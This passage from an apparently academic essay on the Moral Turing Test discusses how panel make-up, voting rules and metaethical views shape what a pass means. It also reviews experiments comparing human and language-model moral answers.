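Arnold and Scheutz point out that moral dilemmas, unlike arithmetic problems, have no agreed answers. If a witness approves of pushing the bystander off the bridge, a judge who disagrees cannot tell whether the witness has made a mistake or holds a considered view. Testers can also add harder sums to an arithmetic test without changing what counts as a right answer, whereas adding harder dilemmas to a moral test will mostly add disagreement.

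The choice of dilemma can change which theory the same judges appear to hold. In the trolley problem, most people approve of steering the trolley onto the branch line but disapprove of pushing a bystander off a bridge to stop it. A machine that always saves the larger number would therefore do well with an ordinary panel if the testers used the branch line case, and badly if they used the bridge case.

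Testers also have to decide which questions count as moral. Someone who thinks morality is about harm will write cases about rescues, lies and medical treatment. A utilitarian who objects to factory farming would add choices about food. She thinks a machine that orders lentils for the office behaves better than a person who orders beef, while her colleagues may see no moral difference. A religious judge might want to know how each agent treats a sacred place, which trolley cases don't test.

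These broader concerns can also affect judgments about harm. Chen and Xie asked participants how much weight various considerations deserve, including purity, meaning respect for sacred standards and common decency. People who gave purity more weight were less likely to approve of diverting the train, and people who cared more about keeping conduct in proportion to its consequences were more likely to approve. Chen and Xie present these findings as exploratory.

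### Whose votes count

Suppose that in the bridge case the machine pushes, the human refuses and each of 100 judges applies one theory. The machine fails if at least 59 judges vote against it, so it passes if 45 are deontologists and the rest are consequentialists, but fails if 60 are deontologists.

The table also shows what happens if the two agents change places, so that the machine refuses and the human pushes.

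| Deontologists among 100 judges | Machine that pushes | Machine that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 votes against, passes | 70 votes against, fails |
| 45 | 45 votes against, passes | 55 votes against, passes |
| 60 | 60 votes against, fails | 40 votes against, passes |

With 45 deontologists among 100 judges, both machines pass because there are few votes, not because the test tolerates disagreement. If the testers recruit 1,000 judges in the same proportions, 550 vote against the machine that refuses, and it fails because 527 votes are enough. Both machines pass if a panel of 100 has between 42 and 58 deontologists, but a panel of 1,000 must have between 474 and 526. Adding judges lets the testers measure the panel's opinion more precisely, which leaves less room for a machine that disagrees with the majority.

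A panel drawn at random from the public would give every citizen an equal chance to judge, but the result would reflect the local majority view, so the same machine might pass in one country and fail in another. Testers could instead give each moral theory the same number of seats, but they would then need to list the theories and decide how finely to divide them. For example, if utilitarians get ten seats, testers would have to decide whether those who value pleasure and those who value satisfied preferences should share the ten or get ten each.

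The result also depends on the voting rule. Suppose the 45 deontologists regard pushing as murder, while the 55 consequentialists regard refusing as a forgivable loss of nerve. The testers ask every judge to rate, from 0 to 10, how much worse the less moral agent behaved. If each deontologist gives the machine 9 points and each consequentialist gives the human 4, the machine has 405 points against it and the human has 220, so the machine fails a test it would have passed by a simple count of judges. To add the ratings, the testers must assume that a point means the same to every judge, and a consequentialist could reply that her 4 was as severe as a deontologist's 9.

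Even the wording of the question can change how people vote. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 of the 1,002 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it. They may have felt that every option was wrong and that one was still necessary. It is hard to say whether they would call the agent who diverts the train less moral than the one who does not.

### Disagreement among consequentialists

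A panel of consequentialists would not solve the problem. Some machine ethics researchers had suggested consequentialism as an organising principle for moral machines. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) replied in *Which consequentialism?* that the theory has numerous "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. LessWrong's *Moral divergence* describes these as dimensions along which consequentialist theories vary. A consequentialist has to say, for example, whether pleasure is the only good, whether animals and future people count, and whether to judge an act by its actual or expected results.

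Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two burning houses. A young woman with about 50 years to live is in one, and three elderly people with about ten years each are in the other. The human saves the three, and the machine saves the woman. Consequentialists who count lives will prefer the human's choice, while those who count years of life will prefer the machine's, which saved 50 years instead of 30. If 60 of the 100 judges count lives, the machine fails even if no deontologists are on the panel. And if the woman dies in the ambulance of a heart condition that nobody knew about, those who count years and judge by actual results will also prefer the human's choice.

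Shulman and colleagues also compare a machine of roughly human intelligence that implements a moral theory with people who profess the same principles. This comparison raises a problem for choosing a fair human opponent. A utilitarian philosopher may believe that she should do as much good as she can and still buy her daughter a birthday present, because affection and habit shape what she does. A machine that applied only her stated principle might send the money to a malaria charity. Judges would then be comparing a theory with a person who only partly lives by it. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology to succeed fully.

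### One standard for humans and machines

When testers measure a machine against a human, they assume that both should meet the same standard. Anonymous descriptions more or less enforce that standard, because judges can't make allowances for the machine if they don't know which agent it is. If machines should meet a different moral standard, though, the judges need to know which agent is the machine.

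In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to compare people's moral judgments about humans and robots, in two online experiments with 316 participants. They devised the mine-train case that Chen and Xie later used, and put either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" at the switch. In the second experiment, participants learned what the agent had decided. When the repairman diverted the train, 49% called it morally wrong, compared with 15% when he did nothing. The pattern reversed for the robot, as 13% called it morally wrong when it diverted the train and 30% when it did nothing.

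In these figures, whether the agent is labelled a human or a robot matters about as much as what it does. A robot that diverts the train and a human who does nothing draw almost the same share of objections, 13% and 15%. The share is 49% when the human diverts the train and 30% when the robot does nothing.

Malle and Scheutz ran three later experiments, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), with 633, 941 and 423 participants. They illustrated most of the stories with drawings of the agent. The difference in judgments of wrongness did not reappear in any of the experiments, but a difference in blame reappeared in the first and third. The average blame ratings are shown below, with higher numbers meaning more blame.

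| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, second experiment | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| 2016, first experiment, mechanical-looking robot | 48 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| 2016, third experiment, text only | 53 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| 2016, third experiment, mechanical-looking robot | 50 | 32 | 34 | 39 |

The second and largest experiment of 2016 did not reproduce the difference, and the illustrated result in the third was not significant at the conventional level (p = 0.08). Participants also blamed a humanoid robot and a stationary AI system much as they blamed a human. In the first experiment, the difference appeared when the text said that the agent decided to "switch the train onto the side rail", but not when it said "direct the train toward the single miner". The editor of a Moral Turing Test would have to choose between phrases like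 these in every description.

In the first experiment, 35.5% of participants rejected the question, saying that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame, and they often set the scale to zero. Counting these answers makes the machine look better than it otherwise would, but discarding them excludes judges for their view of what machines are, which is also a philosophical choice.

Scheutz and Malle changed the case in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* by telling 199 participants that hitting the single miner would slow the train and so save the other four. His death was then a means of rescuing them, not just a side effect. In this version, 36% thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong not to, with no difference between human and robot. Each participant then judged the other kind of agent. When participants judged the human first, 14% called his inaction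 wrong, but 35% did so when they had already judged a robot that did nothing. This matters for the comparative version of the test, where judges always see two agents, although Scheutz and Malle's participants knew which was the robot and the judges in the test would not.

In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found similar differences in blame in Japan and the United States, with robots attracting more blame when they failed to intervene. Results conflict on whether people apply different norms to humans and robots. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes another experiment by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the kind of agent nor its decision affected judgments of wrongness. According to Chen and Xie, thirteen studies that Malle and colleagues published in 2025 showed that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in cases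 like these, but blame humans less for doing nothing.

Chen and Xie's own participants also judged the robot and the repairman alike when the robot's programmers were not mentioned, with 71.1% finding it permissible for each to divert the train. Other participants read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and only 61.8% of them approved of its action. When Chen and Xie asked about the engineers' decision to program it that way, 62.9% approved. The drop of about nine points in approval of the robot was statistically significant (p = 0.029), while the gap for the engineers narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053). Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or may object to giving a machine such decisions at all, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

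Either explanation would be a reason to doubt that a human is the right benchmark. A repairman decides once, under pressure, about the people in front of him, whereas the engineers decide beforehand, with time to think, for every mine that buys the robot. Anonymous descriptions would present each as a single decision at a switch.

People may also apply different moral theories to humans and machines. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 randomised experiments whose authors concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, nobody can sort the judges into 45 deontologists and 55 consequentialists before the test begins, because the same judge may be a consequentialist about a robot and closer to a Kantian about a repairman. Chen and Xie's matching percentages don't rule this out, because most people already favour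 diverting the train in that case, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. A machine that pushes the bystander might therefore do better if the judges knew it was a machine.

### How often moral theories agree

Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all say that shopkeepers should not cheat children. If they agree about most everyday acts, it might seldom matter who sits on the panel. Some philosophers go further and argue that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act. But each counterpart is built to match one particular theory, so Mill and Kant would still disagree about the bridge case. To match a Kantian's verdicts, for example, a counterpart might have to treat a broken promise as a bad outcome in itself, which Mill's theory does not do.

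The simpler claim, that the theories agree about ordinary conduct, is probably true, but the disputed cases can still decide the result. Suppose 100 judges each read 20 pairs, and both agents behave decently in every pair except the bridge case. If judges may answer "neither", they will do so for the other 19 pairs, and only the 100 votes on the bridge case will count. The machine that pushes will then pass if 45 of the judges are deontologists and fail if 60 are, just as it did when the bridge was the only case.

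The testers could require the judges to choose in every pair. In the 19 ordinary pairs the judges would choose more or less at random, adding 1,900 random votes to the 100 informative ones. The machine that pushes would then pass about 97% of the time with 45 deontologists and about 90% of the time with 60, so the make-up of the panel would hardly matter. But the machine's behaviour would also matter too little. If it did something in the twentieth pair that all 100 judges condemned, it would still pass more than a quarter of the time.

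Theories that agree about what is permissible can also rank permissible acts differently. Suppose one agent spends Saturday helping a neighbour move house, as promised, and another, who has made no promises, packs food parcels for forty families. Neither has done anything wrong. A utilitarian will probably rank the second agent higher, while a deontologist may see no moral difference. Judges in the comparative version of the test still have to say whether one agent is less moral than the other.

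Finally, rare disputes add up when one system makes many decisions. A babysitter might go for years without facing a decision on which moral theories disagree, but a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day would give a thousand disputed answers daily even if the theories disagreed about only one answer in 10,000.

### The most neutral version

The action version comes closest to normative neutrality. Like the imitation version, it only requires judges to identify the machine, but it gives no advantage to a machine that explains itself well. It still favours common behaviour, since a machine that does what most people do is harder to spot. The editor also has to decide which details are morally relevant. But a utilitarian and a Kantian who agreed on the descriptions could both accept the count.

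However, the count provides very little information about morality. It measures how closely the machine's conduct resembles that of the people it was paired with, so a machine can fail by being kinder than they are. The comparative version is closer to what most people want to know, but it lacks the action version's neutrality because its judges have to apply their own moral views.

Testers could keep the comparative version and publish each group's votes separately. In the bridge case, they would report that all 45 deontologists thought the machine behaved worse and all 55 consequentialists thought the human did. Both groups could accept that report if they accepted the labels. A hospital deciding whether to buy the machine would learn who objects to it and why, but would still have to decide whether the objection was sound.

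## What a pass would show under rival accounts of moral truth

Whether an objection to a machine's conduct is sound depends on what makes moral claims true, if anything does. Philosophers disagree about that too, so they can interpret the same test result differently. Suppose a dying patient asks whether his estranged son has phoned. The son hasn't, but a nurse says he has, and the patient relaxes. A care robot in the same situation says the son hasn't phoned and offers to call him. Of 101 judges who read anonymous descriptions of both, 62 say the nurse was less moral and 39 say the robot was. The robot passes the comparative version of the test, which it would have failed only if at least 60 judges had picked it as less moral.

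### Realism and the reliability of the panel

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts don't depend on what people think, and Tersman's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) treats this independence as realism's central thesis. If they are right, whether the nurse behaved worse than the robot was settled before anyone voted, and the vote is evidence about that fact only if the judges are good at detecting it.

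By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of 101 independent judges is almost always right if each judge is right 60% of the time, but almost always wrong if each is right only 40% of the time. Nobody can tell from the vote which kind of panel cast it. If the nurse behaved worse and the judges are right 60% of the time, each judge has a 60% chance of picking her as the worse one. If the robot behaved worse and the judges are right only 40% of the time, each judge still has a 60% chance of picking the nurse, because that is how often they are wrong. A split of 62 to 39 against the nurse is therefore equally likely in both cases.

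A realist must therefore judge the panel's reliability on grounds other than its vote. If she starts with no view about the nurse and is 90% sure that the judges are each right 60% of the time rather than 40%, then after the vote she should be about 90% sure that the nurse behaved worse. A larger panel would not raise that figure.

The pass mark also fits badly with the theorem. If 55 judges had picked the robot as the one that behaved worse and 46 had picked the nurse, the robot would still have passed, because 55 is not significantly more than half. But if each judge is right 60% of the time, that vote is about 38 times as likely if the robot behaved worse as if the nurse did. A realist who trusts the judges should conclude that the robot probably behaved worse, even though it passed.

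Independence is hard to achieve as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they have the same evidence or similar habits of thought. In the comparative version, all the judges read the same two descriptions. Suppose one pair of descriptions in five is misleading, and each judge is right about 30% of the misleading pairs and 70% of the others. On average, each judge is right 62% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 99% of the time, but here it is right only about 80% of the time. More judges would not help, because they would read the same descriptions.

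Realists can still look for signs that a panel is unreliable. Tersman lists their usual explanations for moral mistakes, including ignorance of relevant facts, self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. Testers can address most of these, for example by telling the judges how often patients discover such lies, excluding nurses who have told similar ones, and asking everyone for a second verdict a week later.

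These measures should improve the panel, but in disputed cases nobody can measure by how much. Judges who do well on easy questions, such as whether torture for fun is wrong, may do badly on disputed ones, and as Schuster and Kilov argue, no independent check would reveal it. Tersman also cites Derek Parfit's suggestion that moral philosophers still disagree because people have pursued secular moral reasoning for only a short time. That gives realists some hope of future agreement, but also a reason not to trust today's panels very much.

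### Relativism and the panel's community

Metaethical relativism, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), holds that the truth or justification of a moral judgment is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "The nurse did wrong" may then be true relative to one society and false relative to another, much as driving on the left is correct in Britain and incorrect in France. A pass would show at most that the robot did no worse than the nurse by the standards of the panel's community.

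Relativists can allow that the panel is mistaken, even though it seems easier to trust on their view because a representative group ought to know its own standards. What people think their moral code requires may differ from what its fundamental standards imply. Suppose the community's basic standard is to respect a dying person's wishes, and most members wrongly assume that dying people always want the truth. The 62 judges may then have misapplied their own code.

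Condorcet's theorem also applies here. It requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and a society's existing code can supply one. A relativist has an advantage over a realist, because researchers can check the panel's verdicts against other evidence of the code, such as what people teach their children and what they apologise for.

Relativists have more trouble saying which community counts. A judge may be Dutch, Catholic and a retired nurse, and her profession may condemn a lie that her church would forgive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism points out that the choice of group is itself a morally significant question, and that there seems to be no objective way to identify the groups to which moral truth is relative. Testers who recruit a national panel are choosing the nation as the relevant group, perhaps without noticing.

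Relativists also disagree about whether the relevant standards belong to the person judging or the person judged. If they belong to the person judged, the nurse should be judged by her own community's standards, but it is unclear which community a robot belongs to. Gilbert Harman's relativism makes this problem worse. He argues that telling someone what they ought to do implies that they have motivating reasons to do it, and that such reasons usually come from an implicit agreement with other people. If the robot has entered no such agreement, the judges can like or dislike what it did, but they may have no basis for saying what it ought to have done.

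### From disagreement to relativism

Relativism about communities doesn't explain the split vote if all the judges belong to one community, because they would then have the same standards. The 62 and the 39 can all be right only if they belong to different communities or if moral truth is relative to each individual. The second option, usually called subjectivism, gives up the shared standard.

Disagreement between communities would be better evidence, but the argument would still need several more steps. The disagreement might be about facts. If the 39 judges think the truth would make the patient's last hours miserable, and the 62 think he would take it calmly, both groups may have the same moral view. Tersman gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Two societies may also apply the same basic principle in different conditions,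 which could explain why one accepts polygamy and the other doesn't.

The disagreement would also have to survive in the best conditions people can hope for, with everyone well informed, unbiased and practised in thinking about ethics. Tersman calls such disagreements "radical". One possible example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that white people in the American South were more willing than northerners to accept a harsh response to an insult. They traced this to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violence helped protect a family's cattle. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively conclude that ignorance of the facts doesn't plausibly explain the difference. A realist can reply that few people on either side have examined their views systematically.

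Even a radical disagreement would not establish relativism. A sceptic could conclude that nobody knows whether the nurse did wrong, and an expressivist could conclude that there is no fact to know. A realist could say that there is an answer but people can't discover it.

Relativism also has difficulty explaining the disagreement it started from. If each community means "wrong by our standards" when it calls the lie wrong, two communities that give opposite answers don't contradict each other, just as two people in different cities don't when one says it is raining and the other says it isn't. Some relativists reply that the communities have conflicting attitudes rather than conflicting beliefs. Others say that the communities disagree about a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Either reply may work, but a relativist then has to defend a theory of moral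 language as well as the observation that people disagree.

### Views on which suitable judges settle the matter

On response-dependence views, people's reactions help to make an act right or wrong. Proudfoot's *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) interprets Turing's test in this way and mentions that some philosophers treat goodness and beauty similarly. In the standard formula, the reactions that count may be those of normal or ideal people.

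If normal judges are suitable, and these 101 judges are normal, their reactions are part of what makes it true or false that the nurse behaved worse. But their reactions differed. A defender of response-dependence could say that the majority's reaction counts, that the nurse and the robot are tied, or that the question has no answer. The formula doesn't determine which answer is right, so the theory needs a further rule for split panels.

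Jesse Prinz's theory has no such difficulty because it sets no special qualifications for judges. He holds that an action is right or wrong if and only if some observer approves or disapproves of it, and that a moral judgment is true or false relative to the feelings of the person who makes it. On this view, every judge who sincerely reports her own reaction says something true. The 62 judges and the 39 are therefore all correct, and the count shows only how many people feel each way.

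At the other extreme, Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal-observer theory describes someone who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved experiences, and is completely impartial. None of the 101 judges comes close, so their verdict is only evidence of how such an observer would react. As under realism, the tester has to find out whether the judges are reliable. Firth's description at least indicates how to improve their judgment, for instance by giving them more information about the patient.

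### Constructivism and fair procedures

Constructivists hold that moral truths are what a suitable procedure would produce. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A vote is a poor substitute for that procedure because the judges don't have to give reasons and nobody has asked the patient. He might strongly object to being deceived about his own son, and 62 strangers could have voted his way without noticing that objection, perhaps because they dislike liars. Scanlon would consider what the patient, the son and the nurse could each say against a principle that allows such lies, and one person's serious complaint could outweigh the mild preferences of a hundred others.

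The procedure also has to be fair. If a few powerful people dictate the terms of an agreement, the others may be prudent to accept it, but their acceptance doesn't give it moral authority. A constructivist would worry about a panel that the robot's manufacturer recruited and paid, even if every judge voted honestly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, Condorcet's theorem can apply to moral facts that a society has constructed, provided that the construction came before the vote. Suppose nurses and patients have already settled, after long and fair debate, that nurses shouldn't lie about relatives. The panel can then be right or wrong about what they settled. But if the vote itself is meant to help construct the answer, the judges have nothing yet to be right about, and the theorem doesn't apply.

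Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, describes a kind of construction that never finishes. He begins with a trilemma about how machines should interpret moral principles. A machine with a strict definition of lying will tell a murderer where his victim is hiding. A machine that may interpret its principles freely can justify almost anything, like the computer in *I, Robot* that decides to protect humanity by enslaving it. A machine that learns its interpretations from human behaviour is likely to learn human failings too, and may magnify them.

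Arvan thinks people avoid these problems by negotiating what moral words mean. They work out who around them is committed to treating others fairly, and regard those people as the moral community. They find out roughly which interpretations that community accepts, choose the one that seems best in the situation, and listen to any criticism. Each choice slightly changes what the community accepts. For example, a care robot might not count "I'm sure he's thinking of you" as a lie. If patients and their families accepted this, the community's idea of lying would change a little.

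On this account, a pass can go out of date. One nurse has little influence on what people mean by lying, but a robot used in every hospital might change the standard by which the panel judged it. Arvan wants machines to keep adjusting to such changes, so a panel would have to test them repeatedly.

A random sample of the public would not be a suitable panel either. Arvan defines the moral community by principles such as avoiding coercion, helping one another and bargaining fairly, and says a machine should not negotiate with outright racists over what counts as racial harm. This rule seems right, but testers who adopt it take a moral position before the panel votes.

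### Expressivism and error theory

Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it. Tersman explains that they see a moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, such as two desires that can't both be satisfied. Most of the 62 judges presumably want nurses to tell dying patients the truth, while most of the 39 want nurses to comfort them. The pass shows how common these attitudes are on the panel.

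Expressivists can still call the majority's verdict correct. Many accept a minimal account of truth, on which saying that a claim is true amounts to making the claim. An expressivist who disapproves of the nurse's lie can therefore say "It's true that the nurse behaved worse", and one who approves of it can say that this is false. An expressivist can even call the judges reliable, meaning roughly that their attitudes tend to match those she would endorse. She can then use the jury theorem, but her figure of 60% is partly a moral opinion.

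Error theorists agree with realists that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but deny that moral facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* groups their view with noncognitivism because both deny that moral properties exist. If error theorists are right, all 101 judges were mistaken, like people who vote on which of two women is the more powerful witch. A judge who answered "neither" would be right if she meant that nothing is more or less moral than anything else, but wrong if she meant that the nurse and the robot behaved equally well. A machine whose moral judgments matched a human's perfectly would only have made the same mistakes.

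The philosopher Crispin Wright objected that error theory leaves moral talk in "bad faith". In a passage quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *error theory and fictionalism*, he argues that people who learn that nothing could make their moral claims true ought to stop making them. An error theorist who ran the test would be asking 101 people to choose between two answers she believes are both false. Some error theorists reply that moral talk is a useful fiction that helps people cooperate, and they could run the test to find out whether a machine can take part in it.

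### Competence in a human practice

Philosophers with other views could also read a pass modestly, as showing only that the robot is competent in a human practice. Competence here means that people who take part in the practice find the robot's conduct about as acceptable as a human's. A diplomat can master a foreign court's etiquette without thinking that rules about bowing are true, and an astronomer who thinks astrology is nonsense can learn to cast a horoscope correctly.

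To see whether this reading has metaethical neutrality, suppose that a second panel, in another country, votes 62 to 39 against the robot.

| View | Could both majorities be right? | Could a unanimous panel be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | No | Yes |
| Relativism | Yes, if the panels represent different communities | Yes, if it misapplies its community's standards |
| Response-dependence with normal judges | Only if each community's judges settle the matter for that community | No, if the judges and conditions are suitable |
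| Ideal-observer theory | No | Yes |
| Constructivism | Only if each community has its own procedure | Yes, if a fair procedure would give another answer |
| Expressivism | Nobody can consistently agree with both | Yes, according to anyone who rejects its attitude |
| Error theory | No, both are wrong | Yes, it always is |

People who disagree about everything in the table can still agree that the first panel found the robot's conduct acceptable and the second did not. The modest reading is neutral if it is limited to that claim.

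However, "competence" usually means more than acceptance. A competent chess player follows rules that everyone accepts, but someone who is good at moral reasoning may have to tell everyone else that they are wrong, as opponents of slavery did in the United States before the Civil War. A realist can say that these opponents saw a moral truth others had missed, while a relativist can say that they drew out the implications of values their society already held. If competence includes the ability to dissent well, realists and relativists will disagree about what it consists in, and the reading is no longer neutral between them. The reading stays neutral only if competence means acceptance by the panel, and by that standard a doctor who bled fever patients in 1800 was competent because other doctors accepted the practice.

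Under this thin reading, the judges' votes count the same whatever their own metaethical views, which seem to be mixed. In experiments summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, people were more likely to think there is one right answer about robbery than about abortion. They were less likely to think so when the people who disagreed came from very different cultures. Some of the 101 judges may therefore have thought they were reporting a fact, and others that they were applying local standards.

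A hospital could use the thin result to predict how many families will complain about the robot, but to decide whether the robot should speak to dying patients, it would also need a view about lying to the dying. It might not need a theory of moral truth. A realist, a relativist and an expressivist on its ethics committee could all think that a patient's wish to know about his son matters more than a few hours of comfort, and give the same reasons. They could also disagree, as the judges did, and agreeing on metaethics would not settle who was right about the lie.

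## What happened when people judged machines' moral answers

Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed their test without running it. More than twenty years passed before Aharoni and colleagues tried modified forms of two versions on GPT-4, which passed one and failed the other. Other researchers have since compared language models with members of the public, philosophers and a newspaper columnist. Their experiments show fairly well which moral answers people prefer, but they reveal less about normative neutrality, which depends on whether judges with different moral views reach the same verdict. Few of the researchers asked their judges about those views.

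The models in these comparisons are also old. The newest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025. Zhu and Lazar tested much more recent models, but used written rubrics instead of human judges. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of how people judge than of how well machines reason today.

### A pass and a failure for GPT-4

The human answers in Aharoni's experiment came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. They explained in a few sentences why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. Two trained raters chose the best student answer about each act, partly by how much they agreed with it, but the researchers kept the first answer GPT-4 gave to each question.

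Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks. In the first round they read the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine was involved. For each pair, they said which answer or writer seemed to have more of ten qualities, including virtue, trustworthiness and intelligence, or that they had no preference. Only seven guessed afterwards that some answers came from a computer. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it.

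GPT-4 led on seven of the ten qualities, with no reliable difference on compassion, emotionality or bias. Its lead was consistent across judges but small. A judge who preferred GPT-4 in all ten pairs would have given it a lead of ten, but the median lead, averaged over the ten qualities, was 1.4. In the second round, judges correctly identified GPT-4's answer about 71% of the time. The rate ranged from 58% for answers about a man who set a fire to 82% for answers about trying on a shirt in a shop.

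GPT-4 passed the comparative version and failed the task of the imitation version. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the high quality of its answers may have given it away. A simpler explanation is that judges recognized its answers by their wording and length. When the researchers asked how the two kinds of answer differed, 70% of judges mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer than the students', even though the researchers had told it to be brief.

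Both results need qualifying. Judges could not question either writer, so they could not press for exceptions as judges could in the original imitation version. No one asked GPT-4 to pose as a human, and Jones and Bergen's experiment shows how much difference a persona can make. In the comparative round, GPT-4 had to match a few sentences by a beginner, which is a low standard for a moral adviser.

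The cases also make this a poor test of neutrality. Utilitarians and Kantians both condemn armed robbery, so judges from the two camps could easily prefer the same explanation of why it is wrong. Aharoni and colleagues asked the judges about their politics and found that neither liberals nor conservatives were reliably better at spotting the machine. They did not report whether the two groups preferred different answers, and the average scores would hide any such disagreement.

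### Style, length and popular verdicts

A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. This is plausible, since a longer and smoother answer can seem more intelligent even if its reasons are no better.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) looked more closely at style, using experiments they had first described in 2024. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and the more advanced davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral content, some were "impersonal" dilemmas like steering the trolley onto the branch line, and some were "personal" dilemmas like pushing the bystander off the bridge. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification. Another 153 people then guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer,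 and received a small payment for every correct guess. They also said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

Participants guessed the source of the answers correctly 64% of the time when the machine was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003. They agreed more with the human answers in non-moral scenarios. In personal dilemmas they agreed more with the machines' answers, though this preference was statistically significant only for davinci-003. There was no reliable difference in impersonal dilemmas.

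That preference may have had little to do with how well the machine reasoned. In personal dilemmas, davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing someone less often than the human respondents did, and the judges often rejected such sacrifices too. Suppose 70% of judges oppose pushing the bystander, the machine always opposes it, and 60% of the human answers do. If judges simply agree with answers that share their verdict, they will agree with the machine 70% of the time and with the humans 54% of the time. If 70% of the judges favoured pushing instead, they would agree with the machine 30% of the time and with the humans 46% of the time, even though no answers had changed. The agreement scores combine all the judges, so they cannot show how much of davinci-003's advantage came from shared verdicts.

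Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of style by having GPT-3.5 "humanize" the davinci-002 answers, shortening them and adding typing errors. They showed the results to 77 new judges, who found the machine answers harder to detect but still did better than chance. The preference for machine answers in personal dilemmas also disappeared, which the researchers took as a sign that linguistic quality affects agreement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because earlier judges had shown no significant preference for davinci-002's original answers either.

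Other results count against style alone as the explanation for the judges' agreement. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" strongly affected who the judges thought had written an answer, but mostly did not predict whether they agreed with it. Content mattered more, as judges tended to disagree with justifications that contained words such as "lives" and "save", and to agree with those that mentioned "murder". These words often show which side of a dilemma the writer has taken.

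The effect of an answer's tone may also depend on its verdict. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which people rated a chatbot after talking to it. They saw it as more capable of moral emotion when its tone matched its moral choices, and making it warmer did not have this effect by itself. If that is right, giving every answer the same tone is not enough to make a comparison fair, because the tone may suit one verdict better than another.

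### What irrelevant detail did

Most of these cases made the moral problem explicit to both the judges and the machines. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), a study from Lazar's group, tested what happens when respondents have to find the problem themselves. It compared six language models with ordinary people in two blinded experiments, each with twelve cases. For every case, respondents had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Raters then compared two responses at a time on each of these tasks.

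The first experiment used cases from published collections, which often present a tidy dilemma. The 590 raters rated no model significantly worse than the humans on any task, and they rated several better. The estimates imply that raters would prefer GPT-4o's choice of relevant features to the human one about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 53% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases, took out morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. A story might mention the weather and the colour of the curtains as well as the medicine someone forgot to take. This time, the 586 raters thought three models were worse than ordinary people at picking out what mattered, and none was significantly better. Claude's figure fell to 41%. No model differed reliably from the humans at explaining reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better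 at identifying missing information.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy cases make the models look better than they are. The reversal fits this conclusion, but the second experiment did more than add irrelevant detail. It also used new stories and new human answers, and most of its raters lived in Britain, whereas most of the first group lived in North America. Showing the same raters each story with and without the irrelevant detail would better isolate its effect. Lazar's group came closer to this in its later test on 1,000 cases, but no human raters compared the results.

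The humans had some help in both experiments. In the first, four to six people answered each case, and the researchers kept the best response, judging partly by how persuasive its justifications were. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style between human and machine answers may have influenced the raters.

### Opponents and judges with expertise

Students and members of the public are easy to outperform, so the second experiment also included professional philosophers. Their answers did no better than those of ordinary people on any of the five tasks. Philosophical training may add little in everyday cases, or the raters, who were also ordinary people, may not have rewarded what philosophers are good at. For example, a rater who wants to know what to do may give no credit for carefully separating two meanings of consent.

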